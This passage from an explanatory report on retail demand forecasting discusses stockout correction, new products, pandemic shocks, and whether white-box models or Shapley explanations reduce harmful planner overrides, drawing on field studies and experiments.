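Retailers have to estimate the demand hidden by empty shelves, which M5 entrants did not have to do because the competition scored forecasts against recorded sales. If demand is a steady 5 units a day and the shelf is empty for three days, exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 lowers its forecast to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56. If it skips the days without stock, the forecast stays at 5. Gradient boosting and neural networks need more care, because a zero recorded while the shelf was empty can be both a value the model is trained to predict and an input to its forecasts for later days.

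When some sizes of an article sell out, Zalando estimates the missing demand from sales of the sizes still in stock. If large and extra large usually account for 30% of an article's demand and the other sizes sell 14 units in a week when those two are out of stock, estimated demand is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 units. The method assumes that size shares stay constant and that customers don't buy a different size instead. Kunz and colleagues exclude weeks with estimated demand when they score the model, and they withhold weeks with no stock at all from the model.

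A supermarket cannot use sizes in this way for milk, but it can use the simpler correction of ignoring days without stock. These corrections all require reliable stock records, whichever model the retailer uses. One convenience chain in Fildes and colleagues' review listed inaccurate inventory data among its main problems.

### New products and changing ranges

Exponential smoothing averages past sales, which a new product doesn't have. In 2018 retailers usually relied on a planner's judgement instead, often guided by the early sales of a similar product. New products can take up a large part of the forecasting work. One household goods chain in the review had 20,000 regular products and another 20,000 that were new or sold only for a short season.

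A global model can do something similar automatically. Given a new laptop's category and price, it can base its forecast on the launches of earlier laptops. This was one reason Amazon moved to a pooled random forest. Zalando gives its models details such as brand, category, colour and material.

Kunz and colleagues tested how well their transformer forecast demand for unfamiliar articles by training it on small parts of the range and testing it on about 760,000 articles. Depending on the starting date, it needed training on between 0.2% and 6.6% of the range to beat a forecast that repeated last week's demand. This is encouraging for a retailer whose range changes constantly. It is weaker evidence about newly launched articles, because the model could still use whatever past sales each article had, and the paper does not report separate results for articles with no history.

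### Sudden changes in demand

After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, sales collapsed at 40 to 50 Walmart stores. Bowman said later forecasts for those stores would have been up to 10% too low without a correction. Most machine learning methods are also sensitive to such data, and he estimated that robust versions can take thousands of times longer to run. The alternative is to clean the sales history first, which requires deciding which events will happen again. In Retail Brew's *Walmart taps inventory management system to predict demand ahead of holidays* (2023), a Walmart executive said the system should probably discard data from a snowstorm in Arizona but keep data from one in New York.

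The pandemic made this decision much harder because temporary and lasting changes happened together. Suppose a product sells 100 units a week and sales jump to 200. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, exponential smoothing raises the forecast to 120. If the jump was panic buying and sales return to 100 the next week, that forecast is 20% too high. If demand has really doubled, the forecast is still only 149 after three weeks. A higher weight would help the forecast catch up with a lasting increase, but it would also make the forecast after panic buying even less accurate.

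Tree models that use recent sales as inputs can also follow a change, but only within the range of their training data unless the retailer rescales the sales or retrains the model. In a regression, a forecaster can describe the change directly. Fildes and colleagues suggest marking store closures and stockouts as invalid data, then adding variables for the phases of the pandemic. Some of these variables should also alter the effect of promotions, since shoppers who feared shortages bought far more olive oil on special offer than usual. But each variable adds an effect that the forecaster must estimate from a short period, and someone has to judge whether that effect will continue.

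In the first months of the pandemic, planners replaced the models' forecasts for many products with their own judgement. As of September 2021, Fildes and colleagues had found no published study of how the pandemic affected forecasting at individual retailers, so there was no good evidence on which type of model had performed best.

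## Forecast users and the case for white-box models

A retailer that makes a million forecasts a night will get some badly wrong. If one in 10,000 is absurd, that is 100 a night, and someone will complain. Kolassa argues that the forecaster must then be able to find the cause and fix it, not just say that the number came from a black box. If nobody can explain a few absurd forecasts, users lose trust in the whole system and start changing its forecasts or making their own. A slightly less accurate model that people can understand might therefore lead to better orders.

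Field studies confirm that planners often override forecasts and frequently make them worse. The evidence that readable models would prevent this is much weaker. In one field experiment, employees overruled a readable rule more often than an opaque model.

A readable model helps most when the inputs are right and the forecast is still wrong. If someone forgot to enter a promotion, or the system recorded an empty shelf as zero demand, the mistake is visible in the input data, so finding it doesn't require a readable model. Bad forecasts alone are not a reason to prefer simple models, since exponential smoothing with a multiplicative trend can produce them too.

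### One promotion forecast in a white-box model

Suppose a store normally sells 20 bottles of a shampoo a day, Saturday sales are 1.5 times the normal level, and promotions double sales. For a Saturday with a promotion, a white-box model shows the planner this calculation:

baseline × weekday factor × promotion factor = 20 × 1.5 × 2.0 = 60 bottles

If the planner learns that this promotion has no special display, and earlier promotions without one raised sales by only 40%, they can change the factor from 2.0 to 1.4. The forecast falls to 42, and the forecasts for the other days of the promotion fall in proportion. De Rezende and colleagues cite this kind of correction as an advantage of their white-box M5 entry, since people can adjust its factors for changes the data do not show.

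Other readable models add effects instead of multiplying them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) shows a Memorial Day forecast for a Walmart food product, made with Prophet, an additive model. The forecast starts from a level of 72 units, subtracts 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for Monday, and adds 43.1 for the holiday, which gives about 70.

### The same forecast explained with Shapley values

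A gradient boosting model might also forecast 60 bottles, but it has no promotion factor to look up, because the effect of the promotion is spread over splits in hundreds of trees. Many companies explain such forecasts with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a forecast, the method divides the difference between that forecast and a reference forecast among the model's inputs.

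Take an ordinary weekday without a promotion as the reference, and suppose the model makes these four forecasts:

| | No promotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday | 20 | 40 |
| Saturday | 30 | 60 |

The total difference to divide is 60 − 20 = 40 bottles. Changing the day to Saturday first adds 10, and the promotion then adds 30. In the other order, the promotion adds 20 and Saturday then adds 20. The Shapley value of each input is its average over the two orders:

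- Promotion: (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 25
- Saturday: (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15

The explanation is then 20 + 25 + 15 = 60. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The factorials count the orders in which the inputs in S come before i. Ten inputs can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, so software for tree models uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every order. The software also usually compares the forecast with an average over many past days, not with a single reference day.

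If the store cancels the promotion, the model's forecast falls by 30 bottles, from 60 to 30. On an ordinary weekday, the same promotion adds 20. The 25 bottles credited to the promotion match neither figure and are easy to misread. When two inputs nearly always change together, such as a price cut and a promotion marker, the credit each receives can also depend on which one the trees happened to use.

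The planner cannot correct the model by changing 25 to 10 either. That would lower one forecast to 45, but the model does not store the number 25, so tomorrow's forecast would repeat the mistake. Someone has to change the model's training data, inputs or settings and retrain it, which can also change forecasts for other products. Shapley values can still help an analyst find a fault, for example by showing that an irrelevant input has a large effect.

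Kolassa says that Shapley values are hard for non-experts to interpret and that users typically prefer to see the effects of the inputs added up. Shapley values also add up, so non-experts probably struggle to understand where each number comes from.

### How often planners override forecasts and whether it helps

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at a retailer and three other supply chain companies in Britain. At one, a food company, planners changed 91% of the software's forecasts. The software used conventional statistical methods, so planners were overriding forecasts heavily long before gradient boosting became common.

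At the three companies other than the retailer, planners' changes to the forecasts lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Reductions helped much more than increases, and more than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. If the planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts, the improvement would have been over 20 points. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis of the same companies, found that larger changes tended to help while small ones often did harm. Planners probably make large changes only when they have good information.

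The retailer's four forecasters changed about 8% of 26,000 weekly forecasts. When they raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. The main reason was that they often forecast the stock they wanted rather than the sales they expected. For example, they might raise a forecast from 500 units to 550 to have enough stock for a busy week. If the ordering system then adds its own safety stock, the store pays for the same protection twice.

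In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) ran an experiment with 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants similarly overestimated demand when the company had a high target for product availability, especially during promotions. A white-box model would not prevent this, since the planner is not trying to correct the model. Showing the expected demand and the stock target as separate numbers would be a more direct remedy.

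More recent studies have found similar results. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that overrides typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of the products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. The problem persists with machine learning. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analysed 30 million daily product-store forecasts at a large European retailer. Large increases were more common than large reductions but were often inaccurate, and on average the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

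None of these studies compares planners who could read the model with planners who could not, so they do not show how much of the harm came from opacity.

Overrides can still be valuable. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a field experiment at a spare-parts chain in which merchants could change the forecasts that went into an ordering algorithm. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The experiment also confirmed that more accurate forecasts do not always bring higher profit, so studies that measure only accuracy may misjudge what planners contribute.

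The benefit also depends on the kind of forecast. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a retail field experiment covering about 1,888 products. People added most to machine learning forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. Most daily forecasts for one product in one store have a short horizon and high uncertainty.

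### Do people abandon a model after it makes mistakes?

Psychologists call the tendency to reject useful algorithms *algorithm aversion*. Feddersen cites experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it was more accurate than human judgement. These results support Kolassa's claim that bad forecasts damage trust. But the experiments measured reactions to only a few predictions, so they do not show that a few failures among millions of forecasts would make a retailer's staff stop using its system.

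People do not always start out distrusting algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human advice in estimation tasks. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022), in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, note that participants in those tasks gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 34% to 52%, where 50% means moving halfway from one's own estimate to the algorithm's. Even people who like algorithms may therefore follow them too little when the algorithm is clearly better.

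The most direct evidence from retail comes from *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. In the laboratory, the AI label alone made no significant difference, but people made larger corrections when a poorly performing system was called AI. Planners at the retailer also changed the AI system's forecasts more than the traditional model's. These changes became smaller as the forecasts improved, so better accuracy reduced the planners' distrust.

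### Forecasting experiments with explanations

If opacity causes bad overrides, explaining the model should reduce them. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with about 500 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten periods of sales for ten products, made a forecast, received advice and could then revise the forecast. Everyone received the same advice, which was the best possible forecast, but the explanation varied. The table shows how often participants ignored the advice or adopted it completely.

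| What participants learned about the method | Ignored the advice | Adopted it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| It was the average of the last ten periods | 42% | 17% |
| It was a neural network, with its calculations shown | 20% | 28% |

Explaining the simple average reduced the weight participants gave the advice from 49% to 37%, and their final forecasts had 21% more error. In a second experiment of similar size, Lehmann and colleagues first told participants that demand varied randomly around a constant level. An average then seemed a reasonable method, and explaining it no longer made a significant difference. White-box models therefore risk seeming too simple for the job to planners. A retailer that uses exponential smoothing may need to explain both how and why it works.

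Feddersen's experiment more closely resembles the choice a retailer faces, because one group could edit the model's components. It used Prophet forecasts for ten food products from M5. The 230 participants were online workers with jobs in management or sales, or students hoping for such jobs. Each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three products and received a bonus for improving on them.

| What participants saw | Forecasts changed | Error relative to unchanged forecast | Standard deviation of that ratio | Satisfaction score |
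|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 5.13 |
| Forecast and its components | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 | 4.74 |
| Components they could also edit | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 | 4.31 |

All three groups made the forecasts worse on average, by 5% to 8%, with no significant difference between the groups. People who could edit the components changed fewer forecasts, but some of their changes were extreme. Dragging the effect for one weekday changes the forecast for every occurrence of that weekday, so a mistake or a correction can affect many days at once. The people who could edit components also reported understanding the model least, perhaps because the extra controls made them aware of what they didn't know.

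The experiment was a hard test for white-box models because participants had little training, no information beyond the model's, and no penalty for making a forecast worse. Feddersen had planned to include a fault for them to find, by raising one product's Monday sales by 30% in the last 16 weeks and leaving the model unchanged, but dropped it after people in a trial run found the task overwhelming. The experiment therefore did not test the main claimed benefit of an editable model, that an experienced planner can find and repair a real fault.

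A much simpler kind of transparency has produced a clearer improvement. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes online experiments in which people predicted demand for 20 products and sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportions every time. Suppose the algorithm predicts 100 units and a planner predicts 140. The planner should stay at 140 if the extra 40 units come from a local festival missing from the algorithm's data, but accept 100 if they are a hunch. Settling on 120 is wrong in both cases. This habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

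Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though the algorithm was a black box. With a list of inputs, a planner can see whether the model already accounts for an event such as a festival. Without it, the planner may count the event twice, for example by doubling a forecast that the model has already doubled for a promotion. A retailer can provide this list as easily for LightGBM as for exponential smoothing.

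More detailed information about promotions can also lead to worse adjustments. *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts* (Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes, 2023) combined a case study of a UK retailer with other methods. According to Fahimnia and colleagues' summary, forecasters often misread the information from promotional models and so made excessive changes.

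### Evidence from other decisions

The strongest evidence against the white-box argument comes from a field experiment on stock allocation. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees at a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. For half of the decisions, employees received advice from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the rest, the advice came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, promotions and holidays, according to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

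Employees accepted the machine learning model's advice more often than the simple rule's. When the two methods performed similarly, overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. In interviews, employees told stories about why the simple rule had produced a number, then used those stories to reject the number. DeStefano and colleagues call this *overconfident troubleshooting*.

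However, the employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model, so its opacity was not the only possible reason they accepted it. The readable rule was also very basic. Employees might have trusted a white-box model more if it had accounted for promotions and holidays, as the M5 entry accounted for events with its factors.

Explanations can also strengthen existing beliefs. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports another field experiment, in which people read lists of important inputs as statements about causes, which led to confirmation bias. A retail buyer who already believes special displays raise sales might trust a forecast more because its explanation gives displays a large effect, whether or not that effect is real.

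### How many overrides a readable model must prevent

A rough calculation shows how many harmful overrides a white-box model would have to prevent to make up for a less accurate starting forecast. Suppose planners change 8% of a black-box model's forecasts and each change doubles the error, about as bad as the increases at the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied. The average error then rises by 8%. A white-box model that starts with 3% more error matches the black-box model if overrides raise its error by 4.9%, since 1.03 × 1.049 = 1.08, so it would have to prevent about two fifths of the harmful overrides.

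In Feddersen's experiment, showing the components reduced the number of changed forecasts by only about a tenth. Making the components editable reduced it by more than a quarter, but the remaining changes were more harmful. On this evidence, readability alone would not make up for 3% more error. Training planners or requiring them to record a reason for each change might achieve more. White-box models may also not have more error, because the white-box M5 entry had the best quantile forecasts for single products in single stores.

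### Objections to relying on readable models

A model that is easy to read for one product can be impossible to check for a whole chain. The white-box M5 entry had seven weekday factors and 12 month factors for each of 70 department-store combinations, or 1,330 numbers, which someone could look through in a day or two. It also had three estimated values for each of 30,490 product-store series, more than 91,000 in all, and a large retailer has millions of series. The four retail forecasters Fildes and Goodwin studied together made about 2,080 changes a week. In a 40-hour week spent on nothing else, each forecaster would have had less than five minutes per change.

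In practice, software has to pick out the forecasts that deserve attention, whatever the model. Prophet's developers intended the system to flag forecasts that do worse than a simple benchmark for an analyst to review. In Feddersen's experiment, people improved forecasts on average only for products where Prophet had done worse than simple exponential smoothing. A retailer with a black-box model could run exponential smoothing alongside it and send planners the cases where the simple method has recently been more accurate.

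A model's factors can also be easy to read but attribute sales to the wrong cause. Suppose a shampoo's promotions always run just before Christmas, when demand is 25% higher anyway, and the promotion itself raises sales by 60%. Together they double sales, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. A model without a Christmas factor will show a promotion factor of 2.0, and its forecast will be 25% too high when the retailer runs the promotion in February. A planner who knows the calendar may notice the problem, but the factor alone doesn't reveal it. A Shapley value calculated from the same sales history can be misleading in the same way.

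Trust can also come from results instead of explanations. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) found that showing people how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could eliminate the effect of feedback on their preferences. McKinley and colleagues' finding that planners made smaller changes as forecasts improved also supports this. A record of accuracy is a good reason to leave most forecasts alone, but it does not explain why today's forecast is 600 when the shop has never sold more than 60. To answer a store manager who asks about that forecast, someone still needs a way to diagnose the model.

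### Interpretable machine learning

A readable model doesn't have to be an old statistical method. *Additive models* learn a separate curve for each input and add the results:

forecast = average + effect of weekday + effect of price + effect of recent sales

In an additive model, each variable's effect can have almost any shape, and a planner can see it on a graph. Gradient boosting produces such a model if every tree has only one split, because the splits on each variable, such as price, add up to a single curve. The drawback is that, as in a regression, someone has to add any joint effects, such as that of price and weekday, and a model with many of them becomes hard to read.

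*Cyclic Boosting*, developed by the software company Blue Yonder, predicts sales by multiplying factors instead of adding effects. It sorts each input into groups, such as days with and without a promotion. It then goes through the inputs in turn, multiplying each group's factor by the ratio of actual to predicted sales, and repeats the cycle until the factors barely change.

Suppose the store sells 20 bottles on an ordinary weekday, 40 on a weekday with a promotion, 30 on an ordinary Saturday, and 60 on a Saturday with a promotion. The starting forecast for each day is the average, 37.5. The store sold 60 bottles on the two weekdays against a forecast of 75, so the weekday factor is 0.8. It sold 90 on the two Saturdays, so the Saturday factor is 1.2. The updated forecasts are 30 for each weekday and 45 for each Saturday. On the two days without a promotion, the store sold 50 bottles against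 an updated forecast of 75, a factor of 0.67. On the two promotion days it sold 100, a factor of 1.33. The forecast for the Saturday with a promotion is now 37.5 × 1.2 × 1.33 = 60, which matches actual sales, as do the other three forecasts.

Real sales are noisy and promotions are unevenly spread over the week, so the method needs several cycles and has to limit any factor estimated from only a few days. The result is much like the white-box promotion forecast, except that software has estimated all the factors together. Its accuracy compared with ordinary gradient boosting should depend on how much the effect of each input varies with the other inputs. If promotions double sales on every day of the week, using a single promotion factor loses no accuracy.

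*Automatic Interpretable Retail forecasting with promotional scenarios* (2020) tested the FAIR method (Fully Automatic Interpretable Retail forecasting) on 30 product categories at three retail chains. FAIR forecasts a category's sales in a store several steps ahead, using seasonality, an adaptive baseline and the marketing of both that category and others. Managers can enter different promotion plans and compare the forecasts. FAIR was more accurate than all the benchmarks, including boosted trees, a black-box model.

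Part of FAIR's advantage came from correcting a weakness of penalised methods such as ridge regression. Suppose a category normally sells 100 units, December adds 30 and a promotion adds 50, but most promotions are in December. If the penalty shrinks the December effect to 10, the regression can still fit the 180 units sold during a December promotion by raising the promotion effect to 70. It then forecasts 170 units for a promotion in March instead of 150. FAIR is designed to reduce this error, which matters most to a manager who wants to try a promotion at a new time of year.

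The FAIR test is good evidence that an interpretable model can beat boosted trees on category totals in stores. It does not show that FAIR would do as well on slow-selling products or against the carefully tuned LightGBM models that retailers now use.

### Commercial interests

Many of the people making these arguments work for companies with a commercial interest in them. Kolassa, who concludes that companies will continue to need forecasting experts, works for SAP, which sells forecasting software to retailers. Lokad, which employs the white-box M5 team, also sells forecasting software to retailers. Blue Yonder sells them forecasts, and JDA Software, which supplied Walmart's old system, later bought Blue Yonder and took its name. On the other side, NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud business earn money when retailers use large machine learning models.

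A retailer can test a supplier's claim that its system is explainable before buying it. The retailer can give its planners a set of past forecasts, some with known faults such as a wrong promotion effect, and measure how many faults they find, how long they take and whether their corrections reduce the error. The set should also include forecasts without faults, because a system that leads planners to change good forecasts could cost more than it saves.
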